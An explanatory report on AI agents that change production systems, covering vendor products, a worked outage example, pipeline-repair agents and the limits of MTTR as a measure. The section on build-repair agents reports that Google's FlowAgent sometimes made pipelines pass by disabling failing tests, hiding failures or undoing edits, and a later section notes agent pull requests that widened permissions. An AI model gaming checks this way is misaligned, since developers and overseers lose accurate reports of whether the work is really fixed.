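# AI agents that change production systems: effects on mean time to resolution, engineers' workload and safety

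## What software operations involve, and where AI agents enter

Software operations is the work of keeping software running, which involves releasing new versions, monitoring how they behave, and repairing them when they break. Many large companies give this work to site reliability engineers (SREs), a job that began at Google more than twenty years ago. In other companies, the developers who write a service also run it, an arrangement usually called DevOps. Over the past year or so, the large cloud companies have begun to sell AI systems that do part of the job. These operations agents work toward a goal, such as ending an outage, by repeatedly reading data from the running system and using software tools. Some only advise an engineer, who loses time if the advice is bad. Others can change the live system, and a bad change can take a service down for everybody.

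### How a change reaches production

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in operations, describes a failure at a payment service. It starts with a new release that stores data in memory and never clears it. An ordinary edit could cause this. For example, a developer might keep customer records in a cache (a store of recently used data) so that payments load faster, but forget to give the cache a maximum size.

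The developer submits the edit for a colleague to review. The CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, a series of automated steps, then compiles the code, runs the tests, and installs the result on a staging system, a copy that no customer uses. If nothing fails there, the pipeline installs the new version in production, the live system that users depend on. A careful team makes this last step a canary release, in which the new version goes to a small part of the system first and the rollout stops if it does harm. The cache with no size limit can pass all of these steps, because memory may take hours to fill and tests tend to last minutes.

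A configuration change alters the settings that control how software runs, such as its memory limit, the version in use, the route its traffic takes or who may read its database, without changing the code. One wrong value can do as much damage as a wrong line of code, and it can take effect within seconds. Many repairs are also configuration changes. Most of the example emergency fixes that AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) says its agent may recommend involve returning to the previous release or raising a limit.

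Agents have also entered the pipeline. AWS's agent reads proposed code changes before release and checks whether production access rules would block them and whether the team's alarms would still work afterwards. An AWS walk-through for financial companies links AI tools for writing, securing and monitoring code in a single pipeline that includes human approval steps.

### How an incident unfolds

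In a survey of language models in operations, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) sort the telemetry that running software emits into metrics, logs and traces. Metrics are measurements such as memory use or network delay. Logs are records of individual events, including error messages. A trace follows one request through all the services that handle it. In the payment example, the memory metric climbs steadily. The program pauses more and more often to free memory, which slows payments. When the checkout service gets no timely answer, it resends its requests, and the added traffic slows payments further.

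A team's reliability target, which engineers call a service-level objective (SLO), defines how slow is too slow. A target might require 99.9% of requests over thirty days to succeed within a second. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. A single total outage of about 43 minutes would use it up. An incident is a period in which a service misses its target or is at credible risk of missing it.

Once payments pass the alert threshold, a pager wakes the on-call engineer, who is the person on duty to answer alerts and handle incidents. The engineer may have a runbook, a set of written steps for diagnosing and fixing a known kind of problem. If the problem is new, the engineer has to search the graphs, the logs and the record of recent releases. This search can easily go wrong because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, retries and queues can make a service affected by a fault elsewhere look more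 abnormal than the service where the fault began. In this example, the engineer might well investigate checkout first.

Zhao and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest condition in the chain on which an operator could have acted, which in this case is the faulty release. The engineer can help users before finding it by applying a mitigation, which is any action that stops the harm. For example, restarting the payment service empties its memory and lowers response times for a while. A rollback, which returns the system to an earlier version or setting, works better because it removes the faulty release from production. Even then, the service has not recovered until response times are acceptable again and the backlog of requests has cleared.

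The lasting fix usually comes later, during working hours. The developer gives the cache a maximum size and sends the change through the same pipeline. The team writes up what happened and perhaps adds an alarm for memory growth. If nobody makes this fix and an engineer restarts the service by hand every few days, the restarts are toil, which is repetitive manual work that grows with the system and doesn't improve it.

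### What separates an agent from a script or a chatbot

Software was changing production systems without human approval long before language models existed. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, continuously compares what is running with what engineers have specified, and corrects any differences. A team could also write a script that restarts the payment service whenever memory use passes 90%. Each restart would free memory temporarily, but the script would keep restarting the same faulty release. A simple chatbot could explain memory leaks and suggest a rollback, but its only information about the incident would be what the engineer had typed in.

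An operations agent chooses what to examine next based on what it has just found. Zhao and colleagues count a system as agentic if it has at least two of these properties: an explicit operational goal, a persistent record of its investigation or hypotheses, repeated selection of observations or tools, and a decision to stop, escalate or act based on new evidence. Microsoft says in the guide to its own agent that, unlike a script, the agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another.

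An agent's flexibility can make it harder to test in advance than a script, which does the same thing every time. In *AI in SRE*, a summary of Google's plans, Malesevic and Heiser acknowledge that today's AI-based systems are "not always deterministic". Google therefore sees no need to replace classic automation that already works.

### From statistical monitoring to language models

The simplest alarms use fixed thresholds. These work well when customers use a service in much the same way, but Malesevic and Heiser note that a cloud product with many kinds of workload rarely has one threshold that suits them all. Statistical tools addressed this by learning normal behaviour and flagging departures from it. In 2016 the research firm Gartner introduced the term AIOps, for "artificial intelligence for IT operations", and it came to cover machine learning for detecting failures, tracing their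 causes and helping to fix them.

According to Zhang and colleagues, older AIOps tools needed heavily prepared data, lost accuracy after even minor changes to the monitored system, and required separate models for separate tasks. Work on automatic repair mostly stopped at sorting incidents or recommending a solution. In *AI in SRE*, a white paper on Google's internal tools, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues add that in practice unusual behaviour is often harmless, and a feature launch can look like a failure on a graph.

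Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, eased several of these problems. They can read logs and runbooks as text, and one model can handle several tasks, often without retraining. They can also write scripts and call outside tools, which makes it possible to build agents that act. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 183 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that research interest surged after ChatGPT appeared.

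The case for AI in operations also rests partly on AI in development, because more code changes mean more chances to break something. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that organisations are aiming for up to a fourfold rise in productivity from AI coding tools, and argue that human review cannot grow at the same rate as the code.

### Four levels of authority

An operations agent's permissions matter as much as its ability to reason. At the lowest level of permission, the agent only gives advice, and a person judges it and does the rest. Google's Incident Hypothesis tool is an example. When an engineer declares an incident, the tool uses monitoring data, logs, runbooks and similar past incidents to suggest one likely cause to the on-call engineer, along with some steps for checking it.

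In read-only investigation, the agent does more of the diagnosis than when it only advises, but it cannot change anything. *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (Help Net Security, July 2026) describes how AWS's agent investigates blocked network traffic. An alarm prompts the agent to read firewall logs, routing tables and recent configuration changes. It then identifies the setting that caused the blockage and presents a plan for an engineer to review. Read-only investigation overlaps with advice, since Incident Hypothesis also queries live data. In both cases, a person has to make the repair.

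With action after approval, the agent can carry out a repair once a person accepts it. Microsoft illustrates this with an invented incident in which a service's memory use reaches 94%. The agent finds that nobody has released a new version recently and that a restart fixed a similar problem before, so it proposes a restart. After the engineer approves, the agent restarts the service and checks that memory use has fallen.

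At the highest level of autonomy in regular use, the agent makes changes within set limits and reports them afterwards. Google's AI Operator does this for minor incidents, while critical operations still need an engineer's consent. When it receives an alert, it runs several investigations in parallel and selects a mitigation. It then waits for a fixed period and investigates again if the alert has not cleared. If it cannot find the root cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it passes the incident and its notes to a human.

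Google's scale runs from L0 to L4. L0 is manual work, L1 covers both advice and read-only investigation, L2 requires approval, and L3 allows autonomous action in well-defined cases. An L4 system would manage unfamiliar incidents from beginning to end, changing its approach as it went. Papapanagiotou and colleagues place AI Operator at L2 or L3, depending on the operation.

Few of the systems in the research literature make changes themselves. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and classified each by what its evaluation had tested, rather than by what its designers hoped for. Fourteen gave advice, six investigated without write access, and only two could make changes, both under tight restrictions. One of those two was evaluated in a user study and the other on a set of interactive test systems. Neither evaluation included a controlled comparison of outcomes in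 production. Good results for "AI in operations" therefore usually concern advice or diagnosis and are weak evidence of what happens when an agent makes the change.

### What AWS, Microsoft and Google run today

Commercial products have changed quickly in the second half of 2026, and accounts of AWS's agent from the spring are out of date. AWS previewed its DevOps Agent in December 2025, and it was on general sale by April 2026 (InfoQ, 2026). In late July, the agent's working environment still allowed only read operations on a customer's AWS resources. According to its *What's new* page, AWS added "directed actions" on 25 August, which are operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Those that create or modify resources stay off until the customer enables them.

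*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026) describes a test of the feature three days later on two deliberately broken demonstration networks. In one, the agent planned to restore a missing firewall rule for a database, but AWS blocked the operation because it did not yet support it. In the other, the agent proposed restoring a network route, and the application recovered after Takayama approved the change. AWS has since renamed the product AWS Ops Agent and announced its general availability at its re:Invent conference (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*, 2026). The agent can now change production systems, but a person must still approve each change.

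Microsoft now lets customers choose between approval mode and autonomous mode for its Azure SRE Agent, though early documentation required approval for any action the agent took on a customer's behalf. The product went on general sale in March 2026, when Microsoft said it had more than 1,300 agents running on its own services. A new agent has only read access. Once a customer grants it wider permissions, it can run almost any command in Azure's command-line tool, but Microsoft blocks deletions and all commands to the service that stores passwords and keys.

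Microsoft's *Run Modes* page lists approval mode as the default for new agents but autonomous mode as the default for an incident response plan, which tells the agent how to handle a class of incidents. Microsoft recommends approval mode for incidents in production, but a team that grants write access and leaves the plan's default unchanged would have an agent that acts without asking for approval.

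Microsoft's announcements in November 2026 mostly expanded the range of systems the agent can inspect. The *azure sre agent* blog page describes preview connections that let it investigate systems on AWS and Google Cloud, though Google Cloud access is read-only at first. A new debugging session for Azure Container Apps, a service for hosting applications, proposes fixes but makes no changes.

Google gives its customers' agents less freedom than its own. Its internal system, AI Operator, has handled thousands of incidents. Gemini Cloud Assist, the product it sells to customers, has a preview feature that starts investigations automatically from alerts but makes no changes to the customer's systems, according to an April 2026 Google release note reproduced in Devicebase's *Model Context Protocol support* (2026). Through chat, the assistant can create, update and delete cloud resources if the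 customer has a feature named Agent Actions, according to a software directory's entry for *Gemini Cloud Assist*. Google Cloud explains that in chat the assistant works with the permissions of the person typing, so an engineer who cannot delete a database cannot get the assistant to delete it.

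## How an agent turns an alert into a configuration change

Most operations agents work through an incident in roughly the same order. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) divides the work into eight stages: detect, triage, diagnose, plan, approve, remediate, verify and learn. An invented outage with simple numbers shows what an agent has to work out and where it can go wrong.

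### An outage caused by one setting

An online shop runs its order service as 12 identical copies, and each copy receives 200 requests a second. Every request needs the shop's database. To reach it, the request borrows a connection from the copy's connection pool, which is a limited set of open links to the database. It holds the connection for 0.05 seconds and then returns it, so one connection can serve 20 requests a second. The capacity of a copy is therefore:

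requests per second = pool size ÷ holding time

Each copy receives 200 requests a second. With the usual pool of 20, it can serve 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400. At 14:00 a configuration change cuts the pool to 5, which lowers capacity to 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100. The queue at each copy then grows by 100 requests every second until callers start to give up, and customers see their orders hang and then fail.

### From a burst of alerts to rival explanations

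By 14:06 the on-call engineer has three alerts: slow responses from the order service, errors at checkout, and failed orders in the mobile app. The agent first has to recognise that they belong to one incident. Zhao and colleagues warn that grouping mistakes can hide the evidence that distinguishes one cause from another. Much of the grouping doesn't need a language model. COLA, one of the systems they reviewed, groups alerts by statistical correlation and uses a language model only for ambiguous pairs.

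The agent then chooses the time window to search. Alerts often fire some minutes after the problem begins, because they average several readings to avoid false alarms. The agent looks for when response times left their normal range, which is 14:00 here, and searches back from there. A window starting at 14:05 would miss the cause, and one covering the whole day might include dozens of unrelated changes.

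The agent lists releases and changes to settings, feature flags and permissions made in the window. It finds a new version of the checkout page, released at 13:52, and the smaller connection pool, set at 14:00. Timing alone cannot show which of them caused the problem, if either did.

An agent can easily propose a configuration change without checking who chose the current setting or why. *Reactive Incident Response with Azure SRE Agent* (Samaddar, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a script cut a web application off from its database. Microsoft's agent found that the database no longer accepted connections over the public network and offered to allow them again. The steps Samaddar lists do not include checking who had blocked the connections or why. In a real company, a security team might have blocked them on purpose.

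For the shop, the agent should now write down several possible explanations. The database may have slowed down, customers may be sending more requests, the new checkout page may be making each request hold its connection for longer, or the pool may be too small. Each of these causes would produce different measurements. With the old pool of 20, for example, requests would have started to queue only if traffic had passed 400 requests a second per copy or the holding time had passed 0.1 seconds.

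The best query is one whose result depends on which explanation is correct. Processor use is a poor choice, because a copy whose requests are all waiting has little to do whether the database is slow or the pool is small. The agent can learn more by measuring how long a request waits for a connection and, separately, how long it then holds it. A slow database or a faulty checkout page would lengthen the holding time, while a small pool would lengthen only the wait. In this incident, requests still hold a connection for 0.05 seconds, but they now wait many seconds to get one, and all five connections are busy. Traffic is still 200 requests a second, so only the small pool fits all of these readings.

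Zhao and colleagues recommend that, for each possible explanation, an agent record the evidence for it, the evidence against it and the symptoms it leaves unexplained. They also recommend marking missing data as missing. Otherwise, a service with many sensors can look more suspicious than its neighbours only because it produces more evidence.

### How Diviner ties evidence to hypotheses

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system at Meta that enforces this kind of record-keeping in software, instead of instructing the model to be careful. When an incident starts, a coordinating agent called the Lead identifies the affected services and the time period. It then retrieves a workflow engineers wrote for that kind of incident, along with records of similar past incidents. The Lead divides the investigation into steps and assigns each to a worker agent, which receives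 one question, one written diagnostic procedure and the tools it needs. Workers on independent steps run at the same time, and the Lead adds or drops steps as results arrive.

Each observation a worker returns includes its source, the service and time range it covers, and the outcome of the query. The Lead marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved, and links it to the observations behind that judgment. A hypothesis can come from a past incident, but the Lead needs evidence from the current one to mark it as supported. If a slow database caused last month's backlog of orders, Diviner would still have to measure the database's speed during a new backlog.

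Diviner also distinguishes between a query that finds nothing and a query that fails. Suppose a worker asks how many requests are waiting for a connection, and the metrics system times out. An agent that read the missing answer as zero would reject the correct explanation. Diviner records timeouts, refused queries and malformed queries as failures, which can neither support nor refute a hypothesis. When a valid query returns nothing, Diviner counts that result only for the service and period the query covered. A search for waiting requests between 13:00 and 14:00 would find none, but that would not rule out waiting requests at 14:05.

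Agents' queries fail often enough that failures appear in vendors' demonstrations. In Samaddar's demonstration, the agent requested health-check readings at one-minute intervals and got an error because the monitoring system did not support that interval for that metric. The agent found the fault instead from records showing that all 80 recent calls to the database had failed.

When the Lead proposes a conclusion, a separate review agent checks it against the recorded evidence and turns any unsupported claim into a new question. If time runs out, Diviner gives engineers a partial assessment with the gaps marked. After the incident, engineers can turn a gap into a new diagnostic procedure. Diviner tests the procedure on recorded incidents, and its owner must approve it.

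Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that even with these safeguards, an agent can still choose the wrong query or misread a valid result. The records make such errors easier for an engineer to find. Diviner named the exact cause in 45% of the cases that Meta scored. It has no tools for changing production, so an engineer chooses and applies the mitigation.

### Choosing an action

An agent that can make changes has to choose among several kinds of change. Most would help the shop somewhat, but only some would end the outage safely.

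| Action | Effect on the shop's outage |
|---|---|
| Restart the copies | Clears the queues for a moment, but each copy starts again with a pool of 5 |
| Scale up from 12 copies to 24 | Halves the load on each copy to 100 requests a second, which just matches its capacity and leaves nothing spare for the queue |
| Roll back the configuration | Restores the pool of 20 and undoes anything else that was in the same change |
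| Patch the one setting | Ends the outage if the new value is right |
| Switch off a feature flag (a switch that disables a feature without a new release) | Helps if an optional feature, such as order history, sends a large share of the requests |
| Repair the source code | Could shorten the time each request holds a connection, but the new code needs testing and release |

The platform also limits which changes an agent can make. On Kubernetes, an agent can restart, move, scale or reconfigure a program. Zhao and colleagues point out that customers of "serverless" platforms, where the cloud provider manages the machines, generally cannot restart a particular copy of a program. They can return to an earlier version or change how many requests the program handles at once.

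A fast repair may also be less safe than a slow one. In the database demonstration, the agent offered three ways to restore access. Samaddar approved the quickest, which reopened the database to the public network and let in traffic from any service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. For production, Samaddar recommends admitting only the application's addresses or building a private connection, both of which take longer.

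### Checking, applying and verifying the change

Before the agent writes a new pool size, it has to check that the rest of the system can handle it. The shop's database accepts at most 300 connections. With a pool size of 20, the 12 copies can open 12 × 20 = 240 connections, which leaves 60 for everything else that uses the database.

An agent that knew only that the pool was too small might set it to 50 to be safe. With thousands of requests queuing, each of the 12 copies would try to open all 50 connections, for a total of 600, twice the database's limit. The database would start to refuse connections, including those from services that had been working normally, such as payments or stock control, and the outage could spread across the shop.

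The agent should make this check immediately before applying the fix, because the system may have changed since the diagnosis. Suppose an automatic scaling tool has since doubled the number of copies to 24. With 20 connections in each copy's pool, they would now need 480 connections, so a fix that was safe ten minutes earlier would overload the database.

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that includes such a check and uses separate agents for inspection and changes. The Probe can only inspect the target system. The Executor can change it, but only with commands on an approved list, and the software logs every action. The Executor can ask the Probe for a final inspection before making a change.

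A cautious agent would then start with a canary release to one copy. If the pool size was the cause, that copy's queue should shrink while the queues on the other 11 keep growing. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an agent handling a slow service after a release, which also includes a canary release, along with policy checks and preset rollback conditions.

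A success message shows only that the setting changed. With the pool back at 20, each copy serves 400 requests a second while 200 arrive, so its queue shrinks by 200 a second. If the outage has lasted 15 minutes and no callers have given up, 90,000 requests are waiting at each copy, and clearing them takes seven and a half minutes. An agent that checked after one minute would still see slow responses, and might decide that the repair had failed and try something worse, such as raising the pool to 50.

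If responses are still slow once the queue should have cleared, the change that the agent rolled back is less likely to have been the only problem. Ghosh and colleagues make this point about rollbacks that fail to restore a service.

Samaddar's two demonstrations differ in how well the agent verified recovery. After the database repair, the agent repeated its earlier query and found that all 65 calls had succeeded. In the other demonstration, a script had overloaded a server's processor. The agent ended the two processes responsible and confirmed that they no longer appeared in the list of busiest processes, but it couldn't read the processor's usage percentage. The list is weaker evidence of recovery than the percentage would have been, because the percentage had triggered the alert.

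### A direct command or a commit

An agent can restore the shop's pool size by sending a command directly to the running system or by editing the file where the team keeps the setting. It submits the edit as a commit (a recorded change to the team's files), which goes through the CI/CD pipeline like any developer's work.

The direct command is much faster. In Samaddar's database demonstration, the agent ran its two repair commands within about a minute of getting approval. A cloud provider's activity log will usually show which account ran a command and when, and the agent's transcript may show why. But the team's file still has the value 5. The next release could restore that value and cause the outage again. If the team uses software that keeps production matched to its files, this could happen within minutes.

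An engineer can undo a direct change to a setting by sending the old value, if there is a record of it. Other commands can't be reversed. For example, when the agent in Samaddar's processor demonstration ended two processes, any unsaved work in them would have been lost.

A commit leaves a better record. It shows the exact line that changed, and the pipeline and review add the test results and the name of the person who approved it. But a commit takes longer to reach production. If the build, tests and review take 30 minutes, the shop's 12 copies together fall another 2.16 million requests behind. Engineers can reverse a commit with a second one, but that usually has to pass through the pipeline too. Neither route recovers orders that customers abandoned.

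Teams can use both routes. The agent could set the running pool to 20 by command and then submit a commit that corrects the file. *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) describes Microsoft's agent as both mitigating problems and suggesting longer-term fixes to code or to infrastructure as code (files a tool uses to set up servers, networks and permissions). A team can also give an agent more freedom on one route than on the other. Bilal and colleagues point out that an agent can be allowed to draft a change without being allowed to apply it.

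### Agents that repair failed builds

Other agents work inside the pipeline and repair changes that fail its checks. In *From Assistance to Agency*, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) distinguish the authority to patch code or rerun a test from the authority to alter the pipeline's own rules, such as who must approve a release or what triggers a rollback. A mistake in the rules can affect every later release. In the research prototypes and commercial products they examined, agents mostly submitted repairs as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a person reviews before merging them into the main code, and none could alter the rules without human approval.

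The largest set of results comes from Google. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, which responds when a developer's unfinished change fails a test. It reads the error log and the edit, tries repairs in an isolated environment, and offers one only if the tests then pass. In a trial on 195 failures, three experienced developers judged 131 of the repairs (67%) correct.

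From October 2025, FlowAgent posted repairs on 295,508 changes. Developers opened the repairs on 65,069 of these and applied them on 28,554, slightly under 10%. They never opened most of the rest, so the low rate doesn't mean they judged those repairs to be wrong. Some developers looked at a repair and then typed it in themselves instead of applying it. Others had already started on their own fix, because FlowAgent typically took about ten minutes and a quarter of developers edit their code again within seven minutes.

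FlowAgent sometimes made the pipeline pass by disabling the failing test, adding code that hid the failure, or undoing the developer's edit. Google is adding a step to detect disabled tests and undone edits. The problem also matters for production changes, because an agent that can edit the checks can pass them without fixing anything.

Meta's Engineering Agent had a higher acceptance rate than FlowAgent. According to *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), engineers accepted 25.5% of the nearly 1,600 repairs the agent published in three months. The two rates are hard to compare because Meta's agent took on repair tasks that the company would normally have assigned to an engineer, while FlowAgent offered help nobody had asked for.

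Failures involving settings or the environment seem harder to repair than faults in code. *CI-Repair-Bench* (Muna, Rafi and Chen, 2026) collected 567 real pipeline failures from 103 Python projects and counted a repair as successful only if the project's whole failing workflow then passed. The best of the four language models tested, GPT-5-mini, repaired 18.9% of the failures, including 35.5% of formatting errors and 13% of test failures. For failures in configuration, package installation or the environment, success rates were between zero and 8.8% in nearly every test. All four models were small or are now old, so current ones may well do better, and the gap between formatting and configuration is more informative than the overall score.

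Some failures start outside the team's own files. *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management* (2026) examines the pipeline for SAP HANA, a commercial database, where errors triggered by remote services were the most common cause of failure. Records of related past failures improved the model's proposed solutions more than any other information. Because the same failures recurred, the paper recommends trying ordinary automation first and calling the model only if that fails.

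### Agents that edit pipeline and infrastructure files

Coding agents rarely change the files that define a pipeline. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) studied a public collection of 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. The figures imply that pipeline files made up about 1.1% of the files the agents changed. Developers merged 67.8% of the pull requests that changed a pipeline file and 71.8% of the rest. Automated runs succeeded at almost the same rate in both groups, about 75%. A successful run doesn't necessarily mean the agent's edit was sound, because a run can also succeed when the edit has removed a check.

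Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues used the same collection in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) and found that developers merged 79% of pull requests about continuous integration, compared with an average of 71%. Both findings can be right because Ehsani and colleagues sorted pull requests by purpose, whereas Ghaleb counted every one that changed a pipeline file, including those meant mainly to add a feature.

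Merge rates are also an imperfect measure of quality. In a sample of 600 unmerged pull requests, Ehsani and colleagues attributed 17% to failed builds or tests. Another 38% had closed without meaningful human review.

Infrastructure files are more relevant to the shop's outage because a change to one can open a network path or grant a permission as soon as a tool applies it. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, analysed 349,156 pull requests that changed such files between January 2025 and May 2026. Developers merged 78.9% of those that showed no trace of an agent and were not opened by a conventional bot, 76.3% of those openly attributed to an agent, and 87.4% of those that people submitted under their own names but whose commits showed an agent's involvement.

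The last figure makes agents look better than people because people tend to use agents in projects that accept most changes anyway. Within the same project, developers merged agent-assisted work submitted under a person's name 4 percentage points less often than human work, and openly attributed agent work 10.4 points less often.

Changes to the settings of existing resources are the type closest to the connection pool change. For these, the gap was still 9.3 points when the work was openly attributed to an agent, but only 0.6 points when it was submitted under a person's name, a difference that could be due to chance. Barrak and colleagues cannot tell whether the openly attributed changes were worse or reviewers were warier of changes labelled as an agent's.

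Some of the agents' changes carried obvious risks. When agents added resources to existing infrastructure, 24% of the pull requests also widened permissions. When they removed infrastructure or moved it to another platform or tool, about a quarter of the pull requests might have destroyed or replaced a resource that stores data, although that estimate relies on less reliable labels. Barrak and colleagues did not establish that agents widened permissions more often than people did.

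## What mean time to resolution measures

Companies usually judge a repair to production by how quickly it ends the incident, and the figure they quote most often is mean time to resolution (MTTR). A team adds up the time it took to resolve each incident and divides by the number of incidents:

MTTR = total time to resolve all incidents ÷ number of incidents

Incidents of two, three and four hours, the example in PagerDuty's *What is MTTR?*, give an MTTR of three hours.

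The measure comes from manufacturing. According to Dark Reading's *Why Mean Time to Repair No Longer Serves as a Useful Security Metric*, factories used it for the average time to repair a failed part. Parts wear out in fairly predictable ways, so their repair times were consistent. Software failures vary much more, and companies disagree about when to start and stop timing them.

### One outage, six durations

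Atlassian's *MTBF, MTTR, MTTA, MTTF* lists repair, recovery, resolve and respond as possible meanings of the R in MTTR. ScienceLogic (2026), which sells monitoring software, distinguishes the first three by when they end. Repair ends when engineers have fixed the faulty component, recovery when users have normal service again, and resolution when the team has checked the fix and closed the incident.

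The online shop's outage shows how far apart these times can be. The bad setting took effect at 14:00 and the alerts arrived at 14:06. Suppose an agent identifies the small connection pool as the cause at 14:12, and the old value is back in effect at 14:15, after an engineer approves the change. The queues then take seven and a half minutes to clear. The engineer corrects the team's file and closes the incident at 15:00.

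| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 14:00, fault begins | 14:06, alerts arrive | 6 |
| Time to diagnose | 14:06, alerts arrive | 14:12, agent finds the cause | 6 |
| Time to repair | 14:06, alerts arrive | 14:15, old setting returns | 9 |
| Time to mitigate | 14:06, alerts arrive | 14:22:30, orders flow normally | 16.5 |
| Time to recovery | 14:00, fault begins | 14:22:30, orders flow normally | 22.5 |
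| Time to resolution | 14:00, fault begins | 15:00, engineer closes the incident | 60 |

A company could truthfully report an "MTTR" of 9 minutes (time to repair) or 60 minutes (time to resolution) for this outage. If it reported time to resolution before buying an agent and time to repair afterwards, its MTTR would appear to improve by 85% even if nothing had changed.

The start time of an incident is often a guess, because the operations team has to work it out from graphs. Researchers know it exactly in experiments where they break a test system on purpose. Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, a talk on incident statistics, calls duration "grey data" because people have to judge when an incident began and ended, and their judgments differ.

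### Which stages an agent can shorten

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, divide incident handling at Microsoft into detection, triage (assigning the incident to a team), diagnosis and mitigation. An agent that starts work when an alert fires cannot shorten detection. In the Microsoft data from June 2020 to February 2024, customers or engineers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services before any monitor did, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services.

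Triage also offers limited savings when a monitor detects the incident, because 90.7% of those incidents went to the right team at the first attempt. Diagnosis offers more, because an agent can query several data sources at once and read the records of past incidents much faster than a person can. If the agent also has permission to act, it can shorten mitigation by removing the wait for an engineer to wake up, read the findings and enter a command.

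Saving time before the repair can shorten an outage by more than the time saved. The shop's queues shrink after the repair twice as fast as they grew before it, so each minute saved before the repair also cuts half a minute from the time needed to clear them. If the agent diagnosed the fault instantly instead of in six minutes, the outage would end nine minutes sooner.

How much an agent could do about mitigation depends on what usually ends an incident. Chen and colleagues classified the high-severity incidents in their data:

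| What ended the incident | Share |
|---|---|
| Improvised steps, such as blocking one abusive user | 22.4% |
| The service recovered by itself | 19.7% |
| Rollback | 15.2% |
| Configuration fix | 13.0% |
| Scaling, restarting or redirecting traffic | 12.1% |
| Action by a customer or partner | 10.0% |
| Code fix | 7.6% |

Rollbacks, configuration fixes and the infrastructure actions add up to 40.3%. Current agents can make all these types of change if they have permission, but the total is only a rough guide to what agents could handle, since some of the changes would have needed knowledge or access that an agent lacked.

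Incidents that end by themselves make it hard to measure an agent's success. If an agent restarts a service a minute before it would have recovered anyway, the restart looks like a fast repair. The only way to find out how often this happens is to compare the agent's incidents with similar ones that no agent touched.

### Why the average misleads

In *TSGuard*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1,300 incidents on Microsoft Azure between April 2023 and March 2024. Half the incidents took less than 52.5 hours to mitigate (the median), but the mean was 83.0 hours because a minority of very long incidents pulled it up. The mean therefore overstates how long a typical incident took to mitigate.

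These numbers come from Azure's clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI workloads, not from Azure as a whole. GPU failures caused 52% of the incidents in those clusters, and an agent can quickly identify a broken GPU but can't replace it.

The longest incidents are not necessarily the worst. Chen and colleagues found that low-severity incidents took the longest to mitigate because engineers put them off. Nash found no relationship between duration and severity in about 7,000 incidents, apart from tiny effects at two companies. One incident at the video company Wistia lasted 116 hours, but it involved an update to some logs and the company was not very worried about it. A single incident like that can affect the mean more than several serious outages.

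In an invented example of this effect on MTTR, a team has ten outages in a quarter, eight lasting 20 minutes each and two lasting 300 minutes each. The table compares that quarter with four alternative versions of it.

| What changes | Incidents | Total minutes | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 760 | 76 | 20 |
| The eight short outages last half as long | 10 | 680 | 68 | 10 |
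| The two long outages last half as long | 10 | 460 | 46 | 20 |
| The team prevents the eight short outages | 2 | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| The team also logs 40 trivial alerts and closes each in 2 minutes | 50 | 840 | 16.8 | 2 |

Two of the ten outages account for 600 of the 760 minutes, so halving the length of the other eight lowers the mean only from 76 minutes to 68. Preventing those eight is better for users than shortening them, but it raises the mean to 300 minutes. Logging the trivial alerts as incidents lowers the mean by 78% without shortening any outage.

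The median also has faults. For example, it stays at 20 minutes even if the team halves the length of the two long outages, which would spare users 300 minutes of disruption.

An operations agent could distort MTTR in either direction. If it fixes routine problems before anyone declares an incident, the remaining incidents will be the hard ones, and MTTR will rise. If it opens and closes an incident for every minor alert, MTTR will fall. Such alerts are common. In Microsoft's generative AI services, for example, 11% of the incidents that monitors reported were false alarms.

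### How many incidents it takes to see an improvement

A team that counts its incidents consistently may still have too few to tell whether a new tool helped. Štěpán Davidovič tested this in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report, using a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a random experiment many times on a computer. The data came from three unnamed companies, which had 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents, according to conference slides by Nash (2022).

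In each run, Davidovič drew two random groups of incidents, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, and compared the two MTTRs. *Measuring Incident Duration*, a later analysis of the same problem, reports that MTTR did not reliably show the improvement in groups of roughly 50 to 300 incidents. MTTR could also appear to improve when Davidovič had shortened nothing. The median and the 95th percentile (the duration that 95% of incidents stay below) did little better.

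Incident durations vary widely. At one company, half the incidents lasted less than 67 minutes, but one in twenty lasted longer than 528. With that much variation, the mean of 50 incidents can easily be 25% above or below its long-run value by chance, which is enough to hide a 10% improvement.

Nash's team repeated the simulation with more data and got a similar result. Nash founded the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which by 2022 held almost 10,000 public incident reports from 613 organisations. The team used about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies and shortened half of the incidents in each run. MTTR still got worse in about a third of the runs. Nash concludes that a team cannot use MTTR to judge whether it is getting better at responding to incidents, and VOID's reports advise organisations to stop using it.

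Companies choose what to publish and when to declare an incident over, which weakens VOID's data. Their internal records may be more precise, but better timestamps would not remove the long outages that make the mean unstable.

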